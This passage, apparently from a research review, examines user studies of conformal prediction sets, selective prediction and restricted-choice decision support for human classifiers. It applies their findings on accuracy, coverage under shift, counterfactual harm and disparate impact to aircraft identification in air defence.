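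The ranking of the displays changed on hard images. On hard images that were clear, prediction sets gave the highest accuracy if the sets were small, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. With larger sets, accuracy on these images was only 52.8%. Prediction sets also gave the highest accuracy on hard degraded images with smaller sets. The single label was always wrong on those images, and people who saw it were less accurate than people who had no help.

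On the ten shifted images with the largest sets, which averaged about 91 classes, people with sets did no better than people without help. The other two displays made people less accurate. The top-10 list lacked the true class for eight of the ten images, and people who saw it were right 30.1% of the time, against 52.2% for people without help. These results fit the phrase "some advantage" in Zhang and colleagues' paper better than the statement on their project website that sets "excel" at helping people label shifted images.

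Unaided people did much better on the hard shifted images with larger sets (52.2%) than on those with smaller sets (23.6%). The classifier's uncertainty, measured by set size, therefore did not indicate which images people found difficult. Each group had ten images, so a few recognisable ones could have produced this result. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between images, so the intervals are too narrow to predict results for ten other images.

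### Correct labels that people missed

Every display contained the true class for all the easy shifted images, but people still answered wrongly about 10% of the time with the single label and 20% with sets. On hard shifted images, sets contained the true class 90% of the time, yet accuracy was 45% to 51%, so in at least 39% of cases people saw the correct label and chose something else. On clear images, the display contained the correct label for 60% of wrong answers with sets and 80% with top-10 lists.

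Zhang and colleagues suspect that long sets are tiring to read and that people settle for the first label that seems good enough, but they measured neither. Their participants' accounts suggest a more specific explanation. About 39% of those given sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked it against the set. Hullman and colleagues call the first strategy constraining and the second verifying.

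Verifying a guess against a long set can easily go wrong. Someone might take a blurred husky for a wolf, find "wolf" among 90 names and stop looking, although "husky" is there too. A longer set is more likely to include the wrong guess and so seem to confirm it. A person who starts from the set instead has to compare a blurred picture with dozens of names, several of which may fit.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how bad the mistakes were by counting the steps between the chosen class and the true one in a tree of categories, with a correct answer counting as zero. For hard shifted images with smaller sets, the average distance was 4.2 steps when people saw the sets, 5.7 without help and 6.2 with the single label. With larger sets it was 3.4, although accuracy was about the same, so the wrong answers were probably closer to the true class. A tree of object types would be the wrong measure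 for target identification, because an airliner and a military transport may be close together in the tree, but confusing them could be disastrous.

### Searching, relying and paying

People who saw a single label were the most likely to go looking for a better one. About 60% of them said that they used the category tree, compared with 23% of those with top-10 lists and 28% of those with sets. Zhang and colleagues also counted the people who took every one of their answers from the display:

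| Display | All answers from the display, clear images | All answers from the display, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | 39% | 3% |
| Top-10 list | 95% | 25% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 48% |

On shifted images, people shown sets were the most likely to choose a label from their display, but this isn't good evidence of overreliance. Their sets contained the true class for 38 of the 40 shifted images, so always choosing from the set would have made them miss at most about one answer in 20. Far more of their errors came from choosing the wrong class within the set. The other displays omitted the true class more often, which gave people good reason to choose a label outside them.

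*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes a labelling task in which AI suggestions made people faster, except when they had to open the full list of labels, which reversed the gain. A short display therefore saves time only if it usually contains an answer the person will accept.

At the end, Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep the same display for another 16 images. The averages were $1.84 for the top-10 list, $1.78 for the set and $1.70 for the single label, with widely overlapping intervals. The displays had raised people's bonuses by 88, 98 and 86 cents respectively, so people overvalued all three by a similar amount and did not notice that sets had earned them slightly more. Researchers still need to measure accuracy directly, because stated value can't replace it any more than the trust ratings that Babbar and colleagues collected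 can.

### How fair the comparison was

The top-10 lists and single labels came with softmax scores, and the prediction sets did not, so any difference between the displays could come from the scores as well as from the number of classes. On easy shifted images, the number of classes can't fully explain the difference. People with sets did about equally well whether the sets averaged 5 classes or 28, and a set of 5 is shorter than a top-10 list that contains the same right answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have taken a high score beside the first label as a sign that they could stop there. Of the 35 people with top-10 lists who said they trusted the AI's predictions, about half said they put more trust in predictions with high scores.

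There is some evidence that scores do not matter much. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with visual puzzles in which people were 24.6% accurate alone and 53.5% to 60.5% accurate with AI support, depending on which of four kinds they received. Adding a probability to the AI's answer brought no statistically clear gain over the answer alone. But the AI in that experiment gave one answer, and a score may be more useful for choosing among ten. A direct test would show people the same prediction sets with and without scores, but Zhang and colleagues did not include those two groups.

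A bigger problem is that the sets covered the true class more often in the shifted images people saw than in the shifted images overall. The theory does not guarantee coverage for shifted images. Across all the damaged copies, the sets contained the true class for 91% of images with defocus blur, 86% with snow, 76% with frost, 73% with zoom blur and 72% with glass blur, an average of about 80%. For the 40 shifted images chosen for the experiment, coverage was 95%. The top-10 lists covered about 70% of both the full collection and the 40 chosen images. The sets therefore had a 25-point lead in coverage over top-10 lists in the experiment, compared with about nine points across the whole collection.

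The hard shifted images in the experiment were especially favourable, with 90% coverage. Coverage of such images in the whole collection must have been below 80%, because easy images have a high score for their true class and are almost always covered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to a setting in which coverage stays high, and that a large set with poor coverage might not help. The experiment doesn't show how people would fare with a set of 91 classes that often lacks the right one.

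The damage also made the images harder for people, whose accuracy without help was 53% on clear images and 38% on shifted ones. An operator may be less affected, because fog can degrade the camera image that a classifier uses without changing what the operator knows about an aircraft's speed, height and route. The operator's unaided judgment would then stay more accurate, so a bad display could reduce accuracy by more. Zhang and colleagues suggest future experiments on this case, in which only the AI gets worse, and on deliberate attacks on the classifier.

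### Coverage on other degraded images

The sets in this experiment grew when the images got worse, which kept coverage from falling further. When damage spreads the scores over many classes, RAPS has to include more of them to reach its threshold. The simple method, which has a fixed cutoff for each score, can instead return an empty set if every score drops below the cutoff. An operator would notice an empty set but would get no such warning from a set of two plausible classes that lacks the true one. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, use the simple method for most of their tests, but treat damaged photographs only as a stress test and make no claim about coverage on them.

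*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary split conformal prediction with several methods built to withstand shift, using photographs damaged at five levels of severity. The ordinary method lost coverage. The others kept more of it, but each has to assume in advance how large the shift will be. Their coverage fell once the damage exceeded the assumed level, and assuming a larger shift makes the prediction sets larger.

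Average coverage can also look acceptable while some classes have none. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested models that classify a picture by matching it to text descriptions. They set the thresholds on ordinary photographs for 90% coverage, then tested the models on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. With APS, average coverage fell only to about 86%, but 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and for the worst classes the sets never contained the right answer.

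Longer sets did not solve this. When Sharma and Dutta raised the target to 99.9%, one model's sets grew to an average of 453 classes, and coverage of its worst class was still only 31%. They also could not tell from results on the ordinary photographs which classes would fail. Although these tests used sketches rather than sensor data, someone who calibrates an aircraft classifier in good weather faces the same difficulty, because the types its sets miss in bad weather may not be the ones it often gets wrong in good weather.

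### Showing nothing instead

Since people without help matched those with the largest sets and beat those with the other displays, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions for such images. This approach, called selective prediction, requires a way to identify bad cases, and set length was a poor indicator in this experiment. Sets averaged 28 classes for the easy shifted images with larger sets and 30 for the hard ones with smaller sets, yet the single label was right for all ten images in the first group and wrong for all ten in the second. Withholding predictions whenever a set had more than 25 classes would therefore have hidden some correct labels as well as wrong ones.

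The comparison also assumes that people who are told the classifier has declined to answer behave like people who never had a classifier. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 online volunteers, who judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI was unsure about all 80 images used and got half of them wrong. The volunteers were 58.4% accurate with no message and 61.9% accurate when told that the AI had deferred to them. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the AI's doubtful prediction lowered accuracy, mainly because people followed it when it was wrong.

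The message had a worse effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. For each patient, an AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided which of these to treat. One group saw every rating. For the other, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the ratings that the researchers knew to be wrong and a few correct ones, so errors were picked out more accurately than any real system could manage.

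| On the conditions with withheld or mostly wrong ratings | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Ratings shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Ratings withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings removed the excess of unneeded treatments but did not reduce the number of missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing rating to mean that the condition was absent, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not. Another possibility is that the ratings still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions.

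Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used one before, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the AI withheld its rating, compared with 13 points among the rest. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so something other than prior use may explain it.

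## Allowing people to choose only from the set

In all the experiments on prediction sets described so far, people could reject the whole set and give their own answer. A lenient system allows this, while a strict system accepts only answers from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue for strict systems in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* and compare the two kinds in an experiment with 2,751 people.

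### The argument for a strict system

Someone using a lenient system has to decide whether to trust the set before picking a class. People can be bad at that decision, as Babbar and colleagues found with three sets that lacked the true class. A strict system removes the decision, so good results no longer depend on people learning when to choose a class outside the set.

The designer's choice of the error rate α then controls two sources of error at once. If the set lacks the true class, the answer is certain to be wrong, and α fixes how often that happens. If the set contains the true class, the person can still pick a wrong one, and a smaller α makes this more likely because it produces longer sets. Ignoring empty sets, and treating coverage as exactly 1 − α,

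accuracy = (1 − α) × (share of correct answers when the set contains the true class).

In the experiment, people working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. With α = 0.1, people choosing from the set would have to be right in more than 84.4% of the cases where it contains the true class to do better than they did working alone, and in more than 94.2% to beat the classifier. With α = 0.02, those thresholds fall to 77.6% and 86.5%, but people have more options to tell apart.

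At the extremes of the range, the person decides without help when the set lists every class and must give the classifier's answer when it holds only the top class. A designer who tests the whole range and keeps the best setting should therefore do at least as well, on average, as the better of these two, but only if the cases met in use resemble the test cases.

### What one answer reveals about other settings

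A calibration set of 120 images allows only 120 different thresholds, so there are 120 systems to compare. Testing each of them separately would take a great many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez need far fewer because they assume what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Take one person, one image and two sets that both contain the true class, with the smaller set inside the larger. If the person would answer correctly from the larger set, the assumption is that they would also answer correctly from the smaller one. If they would answer wrongly from the smaller set, they would also answer wrongly from the larger one. In symbols, for a true class y,

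if y ∈ S ⊆ S′, then 1{answer from S is y} ≥ 1{answer from S′ is y},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Conformal sets for one input always nest in this way, because raising α can only remove classes. Suppose the aircraft in haze from the earlier example is really a military transport, and an engineer is considering seven values of α. An operator sees the set for the middle value, 0.15. The table shows what the engineer can conclude about the other six values.

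| α | Set | If the operator answers "military transport" | If the operator answers "airliner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All four types | Unknown | Wrong |
| 0.05 | All four types | Unknown | Wrong |
| 0.10 | Airliner, military transport, patrol aircraft | Right | Wrong |
| 0.15 | Airliner, military transport, patrol aircraft | Right (observed) | Wrong (observed) |
| 0.20 | Airliner, military transport | Right | Unknown |
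| 0.30 | Airliner | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.40 | Airliner | Wrong | Wrong |

One answer settles the outcome at five of the seven settings if it is right and at six if it is wrong. The conclusions at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 don't need the monotonicity assumption, but the others do. The set at 0.10 is the same as the one the operator saw, so the answer would have been the same. At 0.30 and 0.40 the set lacks the true class, so any answer a strict system allowed would have been wrong.

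The search for the best α works as follows.

1. Show someone a new image with the set for the middle value of α among those still in the running.
2. Work out the result for every other value that the answer settles, which is always about half of them or more.
3. Repeat with a new image and the middle of the unsettled values until every value has a result. With 120 values this takes about seven answers instead of 120.
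4. Calculate the average accuracy for each value, with a margin of error, and drop any value whose upper limit is below another value's lower limit. Then start again with the values that remain.

The regret of such a search is the expected number of correct answers lost because the search did not use the best α from the start. The upper bound on regret grows with √m for the standard version of this algorithm, where m is the number of settings, and with √(log m) for the new version. For m = 120, this factor falls from about 11 to about 2, although the bounds leave out constants and the actual reduction in regret could differ. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replayed six search algorithms on the answers they had collected, the two that used the monotonicity assumption had clearly lower regret than the rest.

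The search needs the true class after every answer, which an air-defence crew often can't supply. An engineer would have to run it beforehand on recorded tracks of known identity, which may not resemble those the crew sees in use.

Nobody can verify counterfactual monotonicity directly, because a person can't see the same image for the first time twice. It could fail if an extra option helps, for instance if seeing "wolf" beside "husky" prompts a closer look at the ears. A weaker version is that, on average, people are right more often with smaller sets, as long as the sets contain the true class. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the weaker version on groups of images of similar difficulty and found that it held except on easy images, where people were almost always right. They also scrambled the recorded right and wrong answers to break the pattern. Even when they did this for every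 image, the better of their two search methods found a value of α whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best available. The search therefore seems safe to use even if the assumption is only roughly true.

### Strict and lenient systems compared

The experiment used 1,200 photographs from ImageNet16H, a collection of noisy images covering 16 everyday classes, such as chair, boat, bear and airplane. The photographs had enough visual noise that people sometimes misclassify them. The researchers built every set that their classifier and a calibration set of 120 images could produce, which gave 19,200 image-set pairs. Online volunteers gave 194,407 answers, or about 71 per person. In the strict version, they could choose only from the classes in the set. In the lenient version, the researchers encouraged them to choose from the set but let them pick any other class through an option called "Other".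 If a set was empty, volunteers in both versions could choose from all 16 classes.

People were more accurate with the strict version at every value of α that gave competitive results. At high values of α, accuracy with both versions converged on that of people working alone, because many sets were empty and people then chose from the full list.

This direct comparison on a large sample is the best evidence that restricting choice can help. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's explanation for the result is weaker. In the lenient version, they counted the correct answers given when the set lacked the true class and the wrong answers given when the set contained it. The first number was consistently smaller. But the second includes people who picked a wrong class from inside the set, which a strict system does not prevent. A fairer count would include only people who chose a class outside a set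 that contained the true one, and who would have chosen correctly if restricted to the set.

Suppose that sets lack the true class in 50 of 1,000 cases, and that people with a lenient system get half of those right by answering from outside the set, a gain of 25 correct answers. In the other 950 cases, any answer from outside the set is wrong. If people give such an answer in just 4% of these cases, and would have been right had they stayed in the set, they lose 38 correct answers and the strict system does better. When coverage is high, answering from outside the set can help in far fewer cases than it can hurt.

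The balance shifts toward the lenient system if coverage falls. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, sets with a 95% coverage target contained the true class for only 73% of images with zoom blur. At that rate, 270 of 1,000 sets would lack the true class. People with the same habits would gain 135 correct answers from a lenient system and lose about 29. Even highly skilled users of the strict system could not exceed 73% accuracy, unless some of the sets that lacked the true class were empty and so let users choose from the full list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that all their cases come from one fixed source, and their experiment met this assumption because the calibration and test images had the same kind and level of noise.

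### When the most useful set leaves out the likeliest class

The search finds the best α, but conformal sets may not be the best sets to offer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a three-class example. In aircraft terms, suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for airliner, 0.35 for military transport and 0.25 for patrol aircraft, and the classifier's scores match them exactly. The operator never confuses the two military types with each other, but mistakes either for an airliner 40% of the time. When shown an airliner, the operator picks one of the three types at random.

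| Set offered | Operator's expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.40 |
| Airliner, military transport | 0.41 |
| All three types | 0.49 |
| Military transport, patrol aircraft | 0.60 |

A conformal method adds classes in order of their scores, so it can produce any of the first three sets but not the last, which gives the highest accuracy. When the set excludes "airliner", the operator identifies both military types perfectly and is right in 0.35 + 0.25 = 60% of cases.

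That is an alarming way to gain accuracy in target identification. The system has removed the most probable answer, so every airliner would receive a military label. Because the calculation gives every mistake the same weight, labeling more of the military aircraft correctly outweighs mislabeling all the airliners.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A designer with a dozen aircraft types could check all 4,095 non-empty sets. For longer lists, De Toni and colleagues propose a shortcut that builds sets one class at a time, adding whichever class most improves the operator's estimated accuracy. By that estimate, the resulting sets are always at least as good as conformal ones, but they have no coverage guarantee. The estimate depends on a table of how often people working alone confuse each class with every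 other class. The evidence that these sets help comes from simulations, not from tests with real people.

### Right answers that a strict system makes wrong

A strict system can prevent a person from giving the right answer. Someone who recognises an airliner cannot choose "airliner" if the set leaves it out. The group behind the strict system addresses this problem in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024). They define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person who answered correctly alone would have answered wrongly with the system. They then look for systems that keep the average rate of such cases below a chosen limit.

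Monotonicity makes this rate easy to estimate. If the set contains the true class, someone who can find it among all 16 classes will also find it in a shorter list. Harm can then arise only when the set leaves the true class out, so

harm rate = share of cases in which the person alone is right and the set lacks the true class.

The designer can check both parts without deploying the system. They collect people's unaided answers to cases with known labels, then build the sets and count the cases of each. The harm rate can't exceed the rate at which sets miss the true class. It will usually be lower, because people also misclassify some of the images whose sets miss the true class.

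To enforce a limit, Straitouri and colleagues adapt conformal calibration. Their sets contain the top class and every other class with a softmax score of at least 1 − λ, so λ = 0 gives only the top class and λ = 1 gives the full list. From n calibration cases, each with a true label and an unaided human answer, they choose the smallest λ for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ h,

where k is the number of calibration cases that meet the definition of harm and h is the limit. With 120 cases, a 5% limit allows five such cases and a 1% limit allows none. A small calibration set therefore forces the designer to use longer sets than necessary, and Straitouri and colleagues found that larger ones reduced the problem.

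They tested the method with five classifiers on ImageNet16H, which includes unaided answers from 145 people at four levels of image noise. They left out the noisiest level, where people did poorly. For the other three, they used a statistical model of how people choose to predict how accurate people would be with the sets.

| Noise level | People alone | Range of the five classifiers alone | Trade-off between accuracy and harm |
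|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 78.4–89.2% | Minimal |
| 95 | 86% | 74.5–88.0% | Minimal |
| 110 | 77.1% | 69.1–84.6% | The most accurate systems exceeded a 1% harm limit |

Every setting except the full list caused some harm. The real answers from the strict experiment, all at noise level 110, showed the same pattern. However, the 1% limit may have reduced accuracy only slightly, because settings with a harm rate close to 1% were also among the most accurate.

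All these harm rates assume the stronger version of monotonicity, which nobody can verify. Under the weaker, testable version, Straitouri and colleagues can calculate only a range for the harm rate. The lower end is the rate given above, and the upper end adds every case in which the person alone was wrong and the set contained the true class. For one classifier at noise level 110, the upper end was about 23% at every setting, including the one that lists all 16 classes, which can't harm anyone because it doesn't restrict the person's choice. The testable version is therefore too weak in this case to distinguish a harmful system from a harmless one, and a designer who wants a useful limit on harm has to assume the stronger version.

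Like marginal coverage, the limit applies only to the average over all cases, so a 1% harm rate could mean ten forced errors in 1,000 tracks, all ten involving airliners. Straitouri and colleagues note that their definition counts every wrong answer as equally harmful and that harm could fall unevenly on different groups. They leave weighting errors by their consequences to future work, though it would be essential for a weapon system.

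### Limiting actions in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, report that in classification tasks, people who could choose only from the set have been more accurate than people or the classifier alone. They used a game about fighting a forest fire to test whether this approach also works when each decision affects the next.

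The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and fire spreads at random from burning tiles to their healthy neighbours. At each step the player puts out one burning tile. A tile that nobody puts out burns for three steps and then dies. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

An AI agent, trained by reinforcement learning, values each burning tile by how useful it would be to put out. The system rescales these values to between 0 and 1. It always offers the best tile, and adds any other tile whose value, plus a small random bonus, is within ε of the best. If the values are 1.00, 0.93, 0.85 and 0 and ε is 0.10, the player can normally choose only between the first two. The screen fades the other burning tiles, and the player can't select them. With ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and with ε = 0 the best tile is nearly always the only option.

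The random bonus helps find the best ε by making the average score change smoothly as ε changes. Otherwise, a tiny change in ε could add a tile to many sets and make the average jump. Because the change is smooth, the search can test a few widely spaced values, discard the ranges that do badly and look more closely at the rest. These action sets have no coverage guarantee, since there is no true class for them to contain.

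The study's 1,600 participants played 16,000 games in total. At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who could choose freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone. These percentages are based on a measure that is roughly the number of tiles lost. If the AI lost a hypothetical 40 tiles in a typical game, the 2.31% advantage would save about one tile.

The improvement over unaided players is large, but most of it came from following an AI that was already much better than they were. The advantage over the AI is more interesting but less certain. It was significant in a t-test (p = 0.01), but the researchers picked the best of dozens of values of ε using the same games, which tends to overstate how well the chosen value performs. The study also had no group of players who saw the same tiles highlighted but could choose any tile. Such players might have done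 as well, so the study does not show that the restriction was necessary.

This game, in which a fire spreads while the player chooses where to act, is somewhat like air defence, where a crew may face several tracks and can deal with only some of them. But an air-defence crew first has to find out what each track is, whereas the player can see the whole forest and knows which tiles are burning.

### Experts who know something the classifier does not

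The volunteers in the strict experiment had only the same noisy photographs the classifier was given, and they were less accurate than it was. An operator may also have heard a pilot on the radio, seen a flight plan or received a report from another unit, and a camera-based classifier uses none of this information. The volunteers' better results with fewer options are therefore weak evidence for removing options from such an operator.

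The researchers recognise that experts often have information the machine lacks. The wildfire paper gives the example of a doctor's conversations with patients. De Toni and colleagues remark that without such information, trying to make a person and a machine together outperform either one alone might not be worthwhile. But neither the image experiment nor the game gave people any information that the AI lacked, so both tests left out the main reason for keeping a human in the decision.

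Operators can still use some of this information in a strict system. If the set is {airliner, military transport} and the operator has heard an airline pilot on the radio, the operator can pick "airliner" with more confidence. But the operator cannot act on information that supports a class outside the set, which is when it would be most useful.

Extra information raises the harm rate as well. Suppose the sets miss the true class in 50 of 1,000 cases. People who see only the blurred image might get 20 of those right on their own, giving a harm rate of 2%. Operators with a second source might get 45 right, giving a harm rate of 4.5% with the same sets. A harm limit calibrated on volunteers who see only the image would therefore be too optimistic for those operators.

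Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez defend restrictions on experts by comparing them to automated systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is only partly convincing. A system that prevents a stall relies on aerodynamics, which don't depend on what the pilot knows. But a prediction set excludes a class because one classifier gave it a low score on one input, and the expert may have better evidence.

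Adding more people may not solve the problem. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) simulate a strict system with several experts, using recorded human answers. Their method chooses which experts to consult on each case and excludes anyone whose initial answer is outside the set. It improved accuracy on ordinary images, where most unusual answers are mistakes. In an operations room, someone might give an answer outside the set because only they heard a radio call, and the method would exclude them.

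*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reverses the order of work by having the person propose a set of possible answers, which the AI then revises. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) explains that the designer sets two requirements. The AI must keep the true class with high probability if the person's set contains it, and must add it often enough if the person missed it. Within those requirements, the AI makes the set as short as it can. The AI does not need to know why the person listed a class, so information the classifier never received, such as a radio call, can still influence the result. However, the person has to spend time writing a list before getting any help. Over several rounds, the AI's suggestions also change what the person proposes next, so calibration on earlier cases is no longer enough.

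A designer who still wants a strict system could measure its harm before anyone uses it. Trained operators would identify recorded tracks without the classifier, but with the radio, flight plans and reports they would normally have. The designer would then count, separately for airliners and each military type, how often the operators correctly identified aircraft whose true type was missing from the classifier's sets.

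## Sets that help some groups of cases more than others

A display can raise average accuracy and still make people less accurate on some kinds of case, as happened with batteries and buckets in the trial of fixed lists and variable sets. Cresswell and colleagues followed this up in a second series of preregistered trials, published as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They tested whether sets help people equally with different groups of cases, such as photographs of younger and older people, and whether giving every group the same coverage makes the help more equal. It made the help less equal in all three tasks.

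### Four treatments and three tasks

In each task, one quarter of the volunteers worked without help. The rest saw prediction sets from the same classifier with the same 90% coverage target, but the method for choosing which classes to include varied.

Marginal sets use the same threshold for every case, as the conformal sets in the earlier experiments did. Group-calibrated sets use a separate threshold for each group, computed only from that group's calibration cases, to give the conditional coverage described earlier. Researchers call this method Mondrian conformal prediction.

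Average-k sets contain every class whose softmax score is above a single cutoff, chosen so that the sets hold k classes on average. With 100 calibration cases, four classes and k = 1.5, the cutoff keeps the 150 highest of the 400 scores. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) proves that the best average-k rule never has a higher error rate than the best top-k list of the same length. Average-k sets have no coverage guarantee, so Cresswell and colleagues adjusted k on labelled cases until coverage reached 90%. The resulting sets are almost the same as the simplest conformal sets, which also apply one cutoff to the softmax scores. The marginal and group-calibrated sets used RAPS or a related method, so average-k sets differ from marginal sets mainly in their scoring rule.

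In the first task, people saw a photograph for one second and chose the pictured person's occupation from 20 options. The cases were grouped by the person's apparent age: under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, or unknown. In the second task, people read a short biography and chose among ten occupations. In the third, they listened to an actor speak a short phrase and chose among eight emotions. The groups in both of these tasks were women and men. Each task had 200 volunteers, 50 per treatment, who each answered 50 test cases with no time limit for answering. They could choose any class, even one outside the set, and learned the right answer after every case.

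These groups have no direct military counterpart. The closest equivalent would be conditions a crew knows before it identifies anything, such as weather, range or sensor type.

Cresswell and colleagues measured unfairness by first taking each group's gain, which is accuracy with sets minus accuracy without help. Disparate impact is the largest difference in gain between any two groups:

Δ = max over groups a and b of (gain for a − gain for b).

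If sets add five percentage points for younger people's photographs and one point for older people's, Δ, the difference between the gains, is four points. The best possible Δ is zero, but a display that helps nobody also gets zero, so Δ means little without the gains themselves. Because Δ can't be negative, chance differences between groups push it above zero.

### How higher coverage can lower accuracy

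The 19 calibration aircraft from the first worked example show what separate thresholds do to set sizes. Suppose nine of them were filmed in clear air and ten in haze, with these conformal scores:

- Clear air: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.17, 0.26, 0.44
- Haze: 0.13, 0.21, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.77, 0.85, 0.93

The shared threshold was 0.85, so the prediction set includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.15. With separate calibration at the same 90% target, the threshold is the highest score in each row, so a class needs a softmax score of at least 0.56 in clear air but only 0.07 in haze.

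Suppose the classifier scores two new aircraft, one in clear air and one in haze. It gives the one in clear air 0.80 for airliner, 0.17 for military transport, 0.02 for patrol aircraft and 0.01 for bomber. It gives the one in haze 0.55, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.08, respectively.

| New aircraft | Set with one threshold | Set with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Airliner, military transport | Airliner |
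| Haze | Airliner, military transport | All four types |

Separate calibration has made identification easier in clear air, where it was already easier, but gives the operator no help in haze. Whether accuracy suffers depends on how much worse people choose from longer sets. The next table uses invented averages over many aircraft, half of them in haze. Without help, operators are right 75% of the time in clear air and 60% in haze. When given a set that lacks the true class, they are always wrong.

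| | Coverage | Correct when the set has the true class | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, clear air | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 10.5 points |
| One threshold, haze | 85% | 80% | 68.0% | 8.0 points |
| Separate thresholds, clear air | 90% | 97% | 87.3% | 12.3 points |
| Separate thresholds, haze | 90% | 72% | 64.8% | 4.8 points |

Equal coverage triples the disparate impact, from 2.5 to 7.5 points. The sets for hazy aircraft contain the true class more often, yet operators identify fewer of those aircraft. Accuracy in haze would have risen if operators had chosen correctly from more than 75.6% of the longer sets that held the true class, but they did so from 72%.

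The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the hard group is small. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that under a shared threshold, excess coverage in some groups exactly balances the shortfall in others when each group is weighted by its share of cases, assuming large calibration sets and no tied scores. A small group can therefore fall far below a 90% coverage target while the rest stay only just above it.

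### What happened in the trials

The classifier's single label was right for 70.0% of the photographs, 78.9% of the biographies and 71.1% of the recordings. Its accuracy differed by up to 22.2 percentage points between age groups, but between women and men it differed by only 2.7 points for biographies and 7.8 for recordings. All three kinds of set came close to the 90% target.

| Task | Sets | Coverage | Average size | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest size gap between groups |
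|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 90.2% | 2.52 | 5.8 points | 1.10 |
| Photographs | Marginal | 89.7% | 2.62 | 11.4 points | 0.75 |
| Photographs | Group-calibrated | 90.0% | 2.76 | 2.6 points | 3.16 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 88.2% | 1.52 | 3.3 points | 0.01 |
| Biographies | Marginal | 89.8% | 1.69 | 2.7 points | 0.03 |
| Biographies | Group-calibrated | 89.1% | 1.70 | 0.0 points | 0.43 |
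| Recordings | Average-k | 91.4% | 1.97 | 2.8 points | 0.12 |
| Recordings | Marginal | 90.8% | 1.94 | 3.9 points | 0.07 |
| Recordings | Group-calibrated | 91.4% | 2.01 | 0.6 points | 0.71 |

Group calibration made coverage more even across groups but, as expected, widened the differences in set size between them. In the photograph task, the disparate impact in raw accuracy was 1.77 points with average-k sets, 3.23 with marginal sets and 6.25 with group-calibrated sets.

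Cresswell and colleagues' formal analysis used a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between cases and for each person giving 50 answers, and it reports results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, so an odds ratio of 1.37 would raise someone's accuracy from 80% (odds of 4) to about 85% (odds of 5.48). An odds ratio below 1 means people did worse than without help. Asterisks mark significance at the 5% level.

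| Group | Average-k | Marginal | Group-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Photographs, middle | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, unknown age | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| *Highest divided by lowest* | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Biographies, men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
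| *Highest divided by lowest* | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Recordings, women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Recordings, men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |
| *Highest divided by lowest* | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

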